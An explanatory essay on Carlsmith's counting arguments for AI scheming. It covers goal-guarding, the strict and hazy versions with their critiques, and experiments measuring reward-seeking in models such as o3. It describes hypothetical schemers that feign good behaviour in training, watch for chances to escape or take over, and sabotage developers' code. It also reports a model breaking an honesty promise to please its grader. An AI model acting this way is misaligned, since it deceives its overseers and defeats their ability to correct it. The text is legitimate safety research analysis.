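# Carlsmith's strict and hazy counting arguments for scheming

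## What is the counting argument for scheming?

The counting argument for scheming is that if we train an advanced AI with machine learning, we should expect it to be a schemer, because far more possible goals lead to scheming than to good performance for any other reason. A schemer is an AI that performs well in training only as a means to gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. Training rewards behaviour, and AIs with quite different goals can behave alike while being trained, so an AI that wants what its developers reward may perform as well as a schemer.

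The most detailed treatment is *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long report that Joe Carlsmith published in November 2023 while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Much of the earlier literature calls scheming "deceptive alignment". Carlsmith avoids that term because readers easily confuse it with the broader case of an AI pretending, for any reason, to have safer motives than it has. He estimated the chance of scheming at roughly 25%, given certain assumptions about the AI, and based much of that estimate on some version of the counting argument.

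### The AI in question

Carlsmith assumes that AI is developed broadly as it was in 2023. Developers first train a large neural network to predict text, then refine it on real-world tasks with reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic graders give its behaviour a score, called the reward. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in small steps that improve the score. Carlsmith also assumes that developers lack strong interpretability tools, which would read a model's thinking off its internal workings and might let developers check directly for scheming.

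The model meets three conditions. It is goal-directed, that is, it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, based on a picture of the world. It has situational awareness, meaning it knows what it is and how its developers are training it. It also gets high reward. Carlsmith does not think the first condition is innocuous, but he wants to separate the question of whether advanced AIs will have goals from the question of which goals they will have. He expects situational awareness by default in at least some systems, such as those working live on the internet, because the knowledge is useful there and easy to acquire.

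The argument also relies on a technical notion of an episode, the span of time over which training actively pushes the model to optimise. If training would never penalise a model for ignoring everything after a certain moment, the episode ends at that moment. An episode need not match a natural unit such as a game of chess. A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after the episode ends.

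### Four classes of high-reward model

Suppose that developers reward a model for getting gold coins on the episode. Carlsmith distinguishes four classes of model that could score well.

A *training saint* wants exactly what the developers reward, such as getting gold coins on the episode, for its own sake. A *misgeneralized non-training-gamer* has a different goal that happens to coincide with the rewarded one. If coins were the only gold objects in the training environment, a model that wants gold things in general would have scored as well as the saint. But in an environment where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins, the saint keeps collecting coins, while the other model goes for the cupcakes and loses reward.

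Neither of these models aims at reward. Models in the remaining two classes do, and Carlsmith calls this training-gaming, which means understanding the training process and deliberately aiming at whatever it rewards. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* games training because its goal is the reward itself, or some part of the process that assigns it, such as a high rating from a human judge. A *schemer* has a goal beyond the episode and seeks reward to gain power that would help achieve it. Carlsmith compares these models to engineers who design widgets. One wants to make the widgets the company asked for, another wants good performance reviews for their own sake, and another wants good reviews to get a raise and buy a nicer house. The schemer resembles the last engineer, but seeks power instead of a house.

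These are pure types. A real model could care a little about coins, reward and something else, and Carlsmith only hopes that the analysis of a pure schemer also applies to the scheming part of a mixed model.

### The four steps

With the classes in place, Carlsmith sets out the argument as follows:

1. The non-schemer classes require fairly specific goals. A training saint has to value gold coins on the episode. A misgeneralized non-training-gamer has to value something that correlates very closely with getting them. A reward-on-the-episode seeker has to value reward on the episode.
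2. The schemer class is compatible with a very wide range of beyond-episode goals. A schemer could value paperclips over all time, or staples over all time, or happiness over all time.
3. In this sense there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. If nothing else favours either group, SGD will therefore probably select a schemer.

The asymmetry between steps 1 and 2 comes from how each kind of model gets from its goal to its behaviour. A non-schemer's goal has to be fairly directly about the coins or the reward, because nothing else connects the goal to the behaviour. A schemer makes the connection by reasoning that power would help it get whatever it finally wants, that high reward now leads to power later, and that it should therefore collect coins. A model that wants paperclips and a model that wants staples can both reason this way, so they act alike throughout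 training despite their different goals.

"Fairly specific" in step 1 is a matter of degree. Quite a few goals might coincide with coin-collecting on a limited set of training examples, and one reward seeker might care about the sensor readings, another about the judge's opinion and another about a number in a database. Step 1 requires only that these sets be small compared with the set of schemers. More varied training should strengthen this step, because goals that match the rewarded one by accident would fail one by one as tasks were added, while a competent schemer would adapt to each. It is less clear how to compare the sizes of such sets, and Carlsmith says that "count" is a loose word for a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets too large to enumerate. He mainly doubts step 4, because SGD may favour one class of model over another regardless of how many models each contains.

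The counting argument resembles a simpler, older argument that aligned AI is hard to build. Humans would be happy for a powerful AI to have only a few of all possible goals, so a developer who wants an aligned AI, one with such goals, must hit a narrow target. This proves little on its own. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars either, but people build cars easily because they don't arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith, who credits the comparison to Ben Garfinkel, answers this objection by counting only the models that remain after training has discarded every model that scores badly. The claim is that schemers still outnumber non-schemers among these. The non-schemers include models that may also be misaligned, such as a reward seeker or a model that values gold cupcakes.

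Carlsmith cites two earlier versions of the argument. Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, asked how likely it is that a model picked at random from all models that explicitly optimise for the training objective would be deceptive. Xu reasoned that a powerful model pursues many things, most of them as means to something else, and inferred that most models pursuing any given objective, including the training objective, pursue it as a means. Xu's argument counts the things a model aims at, whereas Carlsmith's counts across classes of model. Xu claimed little originality, citing conversations with Evan Hubinger and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues introduced deceptive alignment.

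Hubinger gives his own later version of the argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Carlsmith objects that its comparison leaves no obvious room for reward-on-the-episode seekers, though Hubinger replied that a model that values human approval fills that place in the comparison. The disagreement matters because leaving out a class of non-schemers makes the schemers' majority look larger than it is.

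### When scheming is worthwhile

In step 2, a goal counts as a schemer's only if scheming is a good way to pursue it. For example, caring about paperclips in the distant future does not by itself give a model a reason to collect gold coins today.

The usual reason is goal-guarding, in which the model performs well so that training will leave its goals intact. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the 2019 paper. Developers reward a robot for going to location A, but its long-run goal is to go to location B. If it heads for B during training, SGD will alter it until it heads for A. If it goes to A, SGD has less to correct, and the robot can go to B once the threat of modification has passed. For this to work, good performance must protect the goal, and the goal must later gain enough power, with enough probability, to justify the effort.

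Carlsmith finds both claims uncertain. He challenges the first by imagining an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for a fortune to give away. While the altruist works, a machine adjusts their brain to favour whatever led to better stacking. Even if the altruist tries hard to stack well, their altruism might not survive, and they might end up loving bricks instead. Something similar could happen to a neural network if its goals are so entangled with its habits and skills that SGD cannot improve one without disturbing the other.

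Katja Grace argued that the breadth of step 2 creates a further difficulty for the argument. If schemers behave identically whatever their goals, the reward doesn't prevent SGD from changing a schemer that wants paperclips into one that wants staples during training. A model that foresaw this change would not get more paperclips by playing along. Carlsmith guesses that it would not play along, barring some elaborate cooperation among the possible AIs. It might tolerate smaller changes, since a model that wants paperclips still has some reason to empower a successor that wants only blue paperclips.

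The claim about future power rules out more goals. A model that cares only about the next six months gains nothing from escaping human control a year from now. A model that wants at least one paperclip and can make a dozen now has little reason to gamble on a takeover, while one that values every additional paperclip equally might accept a very small chance of making 10^70 of them. A model with a modest goal might still scheme if it had no chance of meeting that goal within the episode. But in general, the goals that motivate scheming are long-term and ambitious, and "paperclips over all time" is long-term by definition. The set of beyond-episode goals is therefore larger than the set that step 2 needs, though nobody has estimated by how much.

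Goal-guarding is not the only possible reason to scheme. AIs with different goals might agree to share power after a takeover, or AIs trained in similar ways might have such similar values that each could serve its own goals by helping another. In either case, a schemer would not need to guard its goals, and Carlsmith thinks both cases are compatible with a wide variety of goals. Other possible reasons to scheme give the counting argument less support. A model might value its own survival however much its values change, or want AIs to take over whatever those AIs go on to do. Such a model could scheme without guarding its goals, but this assumes a particular kind of goal, so the argument could no longer rely on the wide range of goals from paperclips to happiness. Carlsmith allows that survival might be a common final goal because things that are useful for many purposes tend to become valued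 for themselves. That would be a separate argument about how training forms goals, and it would need its own evidence.

### Finished models and the path to them

The four steps compare finished models by how well they would score at the end of training and how many there are of each class, as if SGD could go straight to any of them. Carlsmith calls this an argument about final properties and contrasts it with arguments about the path SGD takes. SGD builds a model through small changes, and some designs may be hard to reach that way, as wheels apparently are for evolution. How much this matters is an open question. Chris Mingard and collaborators found that in some settings SGD behaves roughly as if it drew random networks until one performed well enough, in which case the path would make little difference. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence and guesses that the path does matter.

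Arguments about the path training takes give the conclusion only partly independent support. Carlsmith finds that two of them rely on the counting argument, as does a further argument about simplicity.

In the *proxy-goal argument*, training happens to instil an ambitious beyond-episode goal that correlates with good performance, and this goal begins to motivate scheming once the model understands its situation. The main reason to expect such a goal is that so many of the goals training might instil are of this kind. Saying that goals have no time limit by default amounts to saying that beyond-episode goals outnumber the others. However, training penalises such a goal whenever it reduces reward before the model can scheme.

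The *nearest-max-reward-goal argument* starts from a model that already understands its situation but has a slightly wrong goal, such as getting round gold things during the episode. SGD could raise the model's reward by correcting the goal to gold coins, or by removing the time limit, so that the model collects coins in order to get round gold things in the far future. If schemer goals are common, one of them is probably close to the model's current goal. But training will already have brought the model close to the rewarded goal too, and SGD works through small changes that each raise reward, which a partial change toward a schemer's goal may not do. Carlsmith considers the need for small steps a serious objection, though he does not think it rules the change out.

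The *simplicity argument* again compares finished models. If SGD favours simple models, schemers have an advantage because scheming is compatible with the widest range of goals, and the simplest goal in a large set is likely to be very simple. Carlsmith gives this argument little weight of its own. All the models need to understand coins and reward anyway, so a simpler goal saves only some of the parameters that direct a model's motivation at one concept in its picture of the world rather than another. In a rough calculation, he supposes a model with a trillion parameters and 2^50 concepts. A 50-bit label can pick out any one concept, so at one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters.

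## Why does Carlsmith find the strict version weak?

Carlsmith doubts the last of the four steps, which goes from "more schemers than non-schemers could get high reward" to "SGD will probably select a schemer". He calls the argument strict when it makes this inference from the count alone. He accepts that schemers may be far more numerous, but he doesn't see how the inference is supposed to work, and he considers two ways of reading it.

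### Equal chances or equal ignorance

The inference could be a claim about training. On this reading, all possible high-reward models get the same reward, and SGD's inductive biases, its tendencies to favour some models over others that score equally well, don't favour any of them over the rest. SGD is then equally likely to select each model, so it will probably select a schemer because most of the models are schemers.

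There is some reason to doubt that SGD chooses at random among goals that score equally well. Carlsmith mentions epoch-wise double descent, in which a network makes no errors on its training examples but does badly on new ones, then improves on the new ones as training continues. Many networks fit the training examples perfectly, and longer training somehow moves from those that do worse on new examples to those that do better. One explanation is that the inductive biases have had more time to act. This suggests that equal scores don't guarantee equal chances of being selected, though it isn't evidence about schemers in particular. Mingard and collaborators found that SGD resembles random sampling, but this doesn't show that equally good goals are equally likely. As Carlsmith describes their picture, the sampling is over parameter settings, and one goal might take up many more settings than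 another, which would make it more likely to be selected.

The inference could instead rest on our ignorance. SGD may favour some models, but we don't know which, so we treat each as equally likely to be the favourite. This applies the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we know of nothing that favours any of them.

The trouble is that we are just as ignorant about the classes. All schemers have long-term goals and reason from those goals to the value of reward, and SGD might favour or disfavour the whole class because of what its members share. Spreading probability evenly over Carlsmith's four classes would give schemers 25%, while spreading it over individual models would give them nearly everything. Ignorance alone doesn't tell us which to do. (Carlsmith's own estimate of 25% does not come from this calculation. He describes it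 as a number from his gut.)

A formula helps to separate the two quantities involved. It is only an illustration, and Carlsmith does not use it:

odds of schemer to non-schemer = (number of schemers ÷ number of non-schemers) × (average selection weight of a schemer ÷ average selection weight of a non-schemer)

A model's selection weight is how likely SGD is to end with that model, relative to the others. The chance that SGD ends with a model from a given class is the sum of its members' weights, so the formula is true by definition. The strict version assumes the second ratio is 1.

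Suppose there are 1,000 schemers for every non-schemer. If SGD favours neither class, the probability of a schemer is 99.9%. Now suppose we know that SGD favours one class by a factor of a million per model, but have no idea which. If it favours schemers, we almost certainly get one. If it favours non-schemers, the odds of a schemer are 1 to 1,000. The overall probability is therefore about 50%, so not knowing which class SGD favours is quite different from knowing that it favours neither. But if SGD could favour a class by a factor of ten at most, a schemer would be the likely result either way. We can therefore rely on the count only when the ratio of schemers to non-schemers is larger than any favouritism we can reasonably expect.

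### Bob's restaurants

Carlsmith makes the same point with the example of Bob, who has gone out to eat. We don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food, but his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we count restaurants, he is ten times as likely to eat Chinese food as Mexican. But if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may just go to a Mexican restaurant, however many Chinese ones there are. Since we don't know which cuisine he prefers, Carlsmith finds it tempting to move towards giving each an equal probability.

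Carlsmith only says "towards" because the number of restaurants still matters somewhat. With more Chinese restaurants there is more variation in quality, so the best one may be exceptionally good, and Bob might choose it even if he slightly prefers Mexican food in general. Likewise, a large and varied class of schemers might contain a few models that suit SGD unusually well. The simplicity argument, to which Carlsmith gives little weight, is one version of this idea. How much the number matters depends on how much the members of a class differ in ways that affect selection, so ten identical Chinese restaurants would give Bob no more reason to eat Chinese food than one would.

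### A hundred steps against 2^100

Even a huge majority of schemer goals might be easy to overcome. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, or about 10^30 to 1. If SGD chose among them at random, it would almost certainly pick a schemer goal. But if each step of gradient descent can cut the space of remaining goals at least in half (one bit of selection), a hundred steps could offset the whole majority, and ten more would leave the odds at about 1,000 to 1 against a schemer. Carlsmith understands, from an informal conversation, that training a model with over a trillion parameters might take more than a million steps. If SGD favored non-schemers even slightly, using a hundred of those steps to select one would be worthwhile.

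Carlsmith says he "just made up" the ratio, and the halving is also a supposition. The example shows how quickly repeated selection can overcome a large number, but it is not an estimate of how hard it would be to avoid a schemer.

In *Summing up*, the closing assessment of his report, Carlsmith returns to the comparison with car parts and adds two more. Most parameter settings of a neural network don't produce a working chatbot, but SGD finds some that do. Most people are not called Joseph Carlsmith, but if a stranger tells you that this is his name, you believe him, because his word is strong enough evidence to overcome the long odds. If one person in a million had the name, about 20 bits of evidence would bring the odds to even.

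In each of these cases, however, something distinguishes the target from the alternatives. An engineer can tell whether the car runs. If every stranger introduced himself as Joseph Carlsmith, you would learn nothing from hearing the name. Likewise, the hundred steps must eliminate a larger share of the schemer goals than of the non-schemer goals. A step that eliminates half of each leaves the ratio at 2^100 to 1. The counting argument compares models that all get high reward, and if they get exactly the same reward for exactly the same behaviour, rewarding that behaviour does not make SGD favour the non-schemers.

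### What equal reward does to a majority

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general condition for training to change how common a trait is. They treat a model's possible outputs as a population and find that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, applies to it:

change in average trait = covariance of reinforcement and trait + average change in the trait itself

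Reinforcement is the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability. The last term weights each output by its reinforcement. This term is zero if the trait is visible in the output, because a training step doesn't change whether a given answer is flattering. It may not be zero for an internal trait, because a training step can change a model's internal processing without changing its answer.

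Reward can change a trait without targeting it. In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. So training could select against scheming in this way, without detecting schemers, but only if scheming goes along with at least slightly worse answers.

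Equal reward may even help whichever class is ahead. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines a simple learner that chooses among three options, two of which earn the same high reward. Each update to an option is proportional to how much better than average it is, multiplied by how often the learner already chooses it. If the two good options have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both beat the average by A, then

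rate of change of log(p₁ ÷ p₂) ∝ (p₁ − p₂) × A

The option that starts ahead therefore pulls further ahead, although it is no better. When the two start equal and the learner learns from only a limited sample of attempts, early luck decides which one takes over. Geodesic gets the same result when the options are an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that lead to the same behaviour in training. The training curves look identical, and the difference appears only in new situations.

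A real difference in reward changes this. In another version, an honest approach solves 80% of tasks and a cheat always works. If cheating starts out rare, the learner becomes honest first, but with enough training it moves to the cheat. In the idealised form of the model, the option with the highest reward always wins eventually. This supports Carlsmith's view that persistent selection can overcome a bad start, but it might take a very long time. If the initial probabilities followed the 2^100 count, the learner would practically never try a non-schemer, so SGD would practically never get to reinforce one.

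*Physics of RL* gives mixed evidence from another toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training makes reasoning about how to get reward dominant even if it was very rare at the start. But the boundary is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so the diversity required grows as a power of the initial rarity. Selection is much easier under Carlsmith's halving, since squaring the ratio of schemers to non-schemers only doubles the number of steps. Neither toy model shows how large language models behave, and there is no particular reason why their initial tendencies should follow a count of goals, but Carlsmith's assumption of one bit per step is still optimistic.

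### The cost of a schemer's extra reasoning

The main difference Carlsmith suggests between the classes is that schemers have to do reasoning that other models can skip. A schemer has to work out that getting reward now serves its long-term goal. It has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over, without falling into developers' traps. And if it tries to undermine its developers in the meantime, for example by planting flaws in their code, it has to do that work and conceal it.

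The people most worried about scheming tend to expect it to take little extra reasoning. Carlsmith agrees that a capable model might easily notice that scheming is worthwhile, but he is less sure that it could easily check for chances to act. He compares this to judging whether to attempt a coup in a surveillance state where the police control much of what you know and keep trying to trick you into crime. If the model checks too little, it may miss its chance, and if it checks too much, it has less thought left for the task and loses reward. Undermining the developers would take even more thought, but a schemer doesn't have to do that, and it can pass as loyal more easily if it doesn't.

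Carlsmith makes a rough calculation to compare this extra computation with the advantage of a simpler goal. Suppose that a network can perform at most 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input, and that deciding to seek reward takes ten of them. The schemer then loses about 0.1% of the computation it could have used to get reward. He estimates, conservatively, that a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Computation and parameters are different resources, but he would be surprised if the saving in parameters outweighed a loss of computation a thousand times as large in percentage terms. The calculation assumes that the model has to make the decision again for every input. A model with memory could make it once, and a model that can reason in parallel might lose no time.

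Scheming may also have a disadvantage that doesn't affect the reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer needs some machinery for recognising when to stop seeking reward, and that training never uses it. Unused machinery might degrade, leaving a model that pursues reward or something close to it for its own sake. SGD could then turn a schemer into a non-schemer even though both behave perfectly in training. This is a conjecture about inductive biases, and nobody has yet measured how quickly such machinery would disappear.

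In a discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a commenter argued that slow thinking could count against a model only by lowering its reward. The author replied that a network's depth also limits how many steps it can perform in sequence, and that SGD might favour shorter computations anyway. If the commenter is right, the disadvantage of slow thinking disappears once a schemer is capable enough to perform as well as its rivals.

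### Slack and early accidents

A disadvantage of 0.1% matters only if training is sensitive to it. In *On "slack" in training*, Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how far training lets a model fall short of the maximum reward. Training with little slack is like a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, while training with a lot of slack is like a firm where people only have to make some money occasionally. If training has a lot of slack, a schemer's small handicap could easily matter less than how much space the model has to write out its reasoning, or when the developers happen to stop training.

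This is why Carlsmith is more hopeful when slack is low. Developers might be able to reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. They could also make the extra reasoning a bigger disadvantage, by putting the model under time pressure or making real opportunities to escape harder to tell from traps, although some of these measures would make the model less useful. Low slack does not by itself produce an aligned model, because if the reward is flawed, low slack favours a model that exploits the flaws over one that does what its developers intended. The alternative to a schemer may then be a reward-on-the-episode seeker.

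Low slack also doesn't help if training gets stuck. SGD might produce a schemer early on and then, as Carlsmith puts it, grind it down into a reward seeker because the reward seeker thinks faster. But if no small change to the schemer would raise its reward, it could survive even though a very different model would do better. Carlsmith considers this the most likely way for a schemer to arise, because he expects a direct comparison of the finished models to favour non-schemers.

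In that case the number of schemer goals matters again, because SGD is more likely to find one early if there are more of them. But SGD may be more likely to produce some goals than others at that stage. The early penalty on long-term goals that reduce reward might make schemers much less likely than the number of schemer goals suggests.

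## What does the hazy version claim, and does it survive criticism?

Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. It has two steps:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer while still getting high reward, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue long-term goals.
2. So unless we have some further story about why training won't select a schemer, we should give the possibility substantial weight.

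This doesn't imply that a schemer is the likely result, and it leaves "substantial" weight undefined. It is also open to revision, since a good reason to think that SGD avoids schemers would be the kind of further story that step 2 allows for.

In 2024 Carlsmith restated the argument in a reply to critics. He imagines looking at a newly trained superintelligent model that understands its own training and gets high reward by pursuing some goal, and he asks what that goal might be. He reasons as follows:

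1. A very wide variety of goals can lead to scheming.
2. A non-schemer's goal has to be much more specific to earn high reward.
3. We don't know which goals SGD's inductive biases favour, but we have no strong reason to think they favour those of non-schemers.
4. So, without further information, the large share of schemer-like goals among those that earn high reward should make us quite worried that this model is a schemer.

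Step 3 makes explicit a claim that is implicit in the shorter version's phrase about a further story. The claim is about how training works, so evidence could show it is false.

If the argument doesn't turn the count into a probability, it may be unclear why it needs a count. Carlsmith answers by comparing a schemer with an AI that games training because it wants the AI lab's staff to get a raise. This AI could score as well as a schemer, but hardly anyone worries about it, because only a very particular goal would motivate it. Ignorance alone doesn't separate the two. If we added this AI to Carlsmith's four classes and spread probability evenly over all five, both it and the schemer would get 20%. Scheming is the more serious possibility because many different goals could motivate it, even if that doesn't establish how likely scheming is.

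Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is "not especially principled", and that some of its appeal may come from his exposure to the debate about scheming. The second admission points to a real weakness, because people who have discussed a possibility for years find it easy to imagine, and an argument that relies on a feeling about what deserves weight has no step that would catch that bias.

### A thousand Chinese restaurants

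In the 2024 reply, Carlsmith returns to the example of Bob choosing a restaurant. He had used it earlier to show that a ten-to-one majority of one kind of restaurant doesn't necessarily tell us which kind Bob would choose. Bob now lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and 1 Indian one, and we know only that he ate out on Saturday. Carlsmith's intuitive probability that Bob ate Chinese food is "hefty", and he would find it strange to be confident that Bob ate something else.

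There are at least two simple ways to assign the probabilities, and we can also mix them:

| Cuisine | Equal weight per restaurant | Equal weight per cuisine | Even mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 91% | 33% | 62% |
| Mexican | 9% | 33% | 21% |
| Indian | 0.1% | 33% | 17% |

The mix is an illustration, not Carlsmith's formula. It represents someone who thinks Bob is equally likely to pick a restaurant at random or a cuisine at random. Chinese food is the most likely choice, but its probability never rises above 67%, however many Chinese restaurants we add. Under a strict count, it would approach 100% as we added more.

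The hazy argument leaves open how much weight to give the count. If we gave it 10% instead of 50%, the probability of Chinese food would fall to 39%. The equal weights per cuisine are also somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on how many cuisines we list. Both problems make it hard to get an estimate more exact than "hefty" from the argument.

### The overfitting objection

The same reasoning seems to predict, falsely, that neural networks will overfit, as Belrose and Pope argued in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network overfits when it fits its training examples but fails on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, but an overfitting network can do almost anything with them. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, and by the logic of the strict argument we should expect SGD to produce one. By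 the logic of the hazy argument, there are many ways to overfit and still score well in training, so we should give overfitting substantial weight unless we have some further reason to doubt it.

Many researchers once expected networks with more parameters than training examples to fit their training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite a popular machine learning textbook from 2006, which illustrates the problem with curves fitted to data points. If the formula for the curve has enough terms, infinitely many curves pass exactly through the points, and almost all of them go badly wrong elsewhere.

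In practice, large networks usually do well on new examples. Wider networks usually do better than narrower ones, even though they can express more bad functions, and in one arithmetic task the bad functions vastly outnumbered the good ones. Training can also find bad networks. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding a network for failing on examples outside its training set. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would get 50%. Their parameters were often close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%.

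Belrose and Pope reject the hazy version because they think it relies on the principle of indifference as much as the strict one does. The principle works for dice, they argue, because people make dice to land on each side equally often, but nobody has designed SGD to treat all networks equally. They also object that the hazy version applies the principle to an ill-defined set of "ways" that a model could develop. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

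### Was the expectation unreasonable?

Carlsmith agrees that hazy reasoning would have given overfitting a high probability before anyone had evidence. He doesn't think this would have been a mistake, because people who are uncertain often give high probabilities to things that turn out to be false. Someone who knew about the problems with the principle of indifference, but nothing about machine learning, shouldn't have been very surprised to learn that SGD overfits.

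Carlsmith extends the restaurant example. Bob's city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf. We would have put a high probability on the cinema and been wrong. But he doubts this should much change our view of where Bob had dinner, since Bob may just like golf.

This seems right about a single afternoon, but Belrose and Pope can cite many cases, because networks generalise well across a wide variety of tasks. If Bob had ignored the numbers in a long series of choices, we should expect them to matter less to him at dinner too. We would then give the count less weight in the illustrative mix, but even with no weight on the count, the probability of Chinese food would only fall to 33%. To lower it to 0.1%, we would need evidence that Bob dislikes Chinese food. So the overfitting objection can weaken the case for scheming,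 but it can't by itself support a probability as low as Belrose and Pope's.

Carlsmith considers whether good generalisation might also be direct evidence against schemers. To show this, a critic would have to name a property that SGD favours and that non-schemers have but schemers lack. SGD might favour models that behave the same way on training examples and new ones, but a schemer pursues the same goal on both. It might favour simple models, but schemers can have very simple goals. Carlsmith has not yet heard a good candidate.

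A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post gives an example that is closer to goals. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though an enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted the new levels.

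Another commenter replied that this agent could not have schemed because it did not know it was in training. A strange goal would have led to strange behaviour, which training could correct. A model that understands its situation can have a strange goal and still collect every coin. The example is therefore good evidence about how SGD selects among simple agents, but weaker evidence about the models Carlsmith has in mind.

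Carlsmith also asks what critics of the principle of indifference would replace it with. Suppose that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, and we know nothing that makes any of them more suspect than the others. It seems reasonable to give each resident a probability of about 1 in 1,000, even though the murderer wasn't picked at random. The critics need another account of why this is reasonable, and Carlsmith asks why that account wouldn't also support some worry about schemers. One possible answer is that we know a lot about people and murders, including that a resident's name has nothing to do with guilt, whereas we have no comparable experience of how neural networks acquire long-term goals.

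Some readers took a position between the two sides. One commenter called the strict argument very weak because it assumes that all AI goals are equally likely. They thought the hazy argument was stronger but still only weak evidence, since similar arguments have failed elsewhere in deep learning. Even so, they thought it was too early to put the probability of scheming as low as 0.1%. They were more worried that developers might accidentally reward lying, a concern that doesn't depend on counting goals.

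### Do we know of anything that favours non-schemers?

Carlsmith thinks the argument over indifference matters much less if we have good evidence about SGD itself, and Belrose and Pope briefly offer some. They describe modern deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle cue that it could escape.

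The point about depth is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since they can spread a long chain over many steps. The point about subtle cues is harder to assess. Capable models already have to respond to small details, such as a single wrong character in a program, so the preference for smooth functions can't be absolute. Carlsmith thinks schemers' extra reasoning may count against them, so he doesn't regard SGD as neutral. In his third step, he denies only that we have a strong reason to expect SGD to favour non-schemers.

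The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris put forward in December 2025, includes the number of schemer goals as one consideration among several. In this model, a motivation gains influence over an AI if it leads to behaviour that training selects. A desire for reward and a desire for long-term power can both do this, so it also matters which motivations the network was likely to develop in the first place. That depends partly on the range of schemer goals, but also on the simplicity of each goal and the reasoning it requires. A commenter objected that we learn little from a count unless we base it on the network's prior, or how probable each motivation was before selection began. This is close to Belrose and Pope's complaint, but it allows for a properly weighted count.

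Experiments have since begun to measure one of the rival motivations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what they believe their grader wants, even when users or developers want something else. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader supposedly liked, the model was following the grader. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have worked less well, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

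Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to side with the grader more. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

Another test used a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late version had broken the promise close to 87% of the time, so the main effect was to make it more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded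 honesty.

These results make training-gaming more plausible, but they don't tell us why a model games training. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence. A schemer could therefore produce the same results as a reward-on-the-episode seeker. We can see what this leaves open by splitting the probability in two:

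P(schemer) = P(the model games training) × P(it does so to gain power later, given that it games training)

The o3 results bear mainly on the first factor. The hazy argument also depends on the second, where the wide range of schemer goals has to be weighed against the more direct motivation of wanting reward. To tell schemers from models that want reward, researchers might have to observe how they behave when the grader can no longer affect anything a schemer cares about.

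The effect may also depend on the model or the training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with versions released from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 results, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

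Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a formal way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* gave a similar prediction. But scheming also works across many tasks, because a schemer seeks reward in all of them. Varied training might therefore remove narrow habits without favouring reward seekers over schemers.

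Non-schemers may also be more varied than Carlsmith's classes suggest. Redwood Research describes several motivations close to reward-seeking, such as seeking the return on an individual action instead of the reward for the whole episode. Each would give SGD another way to produce a model that scores well without scheming. This somewhat narrows the gap in variety between schemers and non-schemers that the hazy argument relies on, though the range of possible schemer goals is still much wider.

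None of this gives us a strong reason to think that SGD favours non-schemers, so Carlsmith's third step survives for now. But that is mostly because nobody has measured which kind of model SGD favours, and better measurements could still support the step or undermine it.

### Carlsmith's 25%

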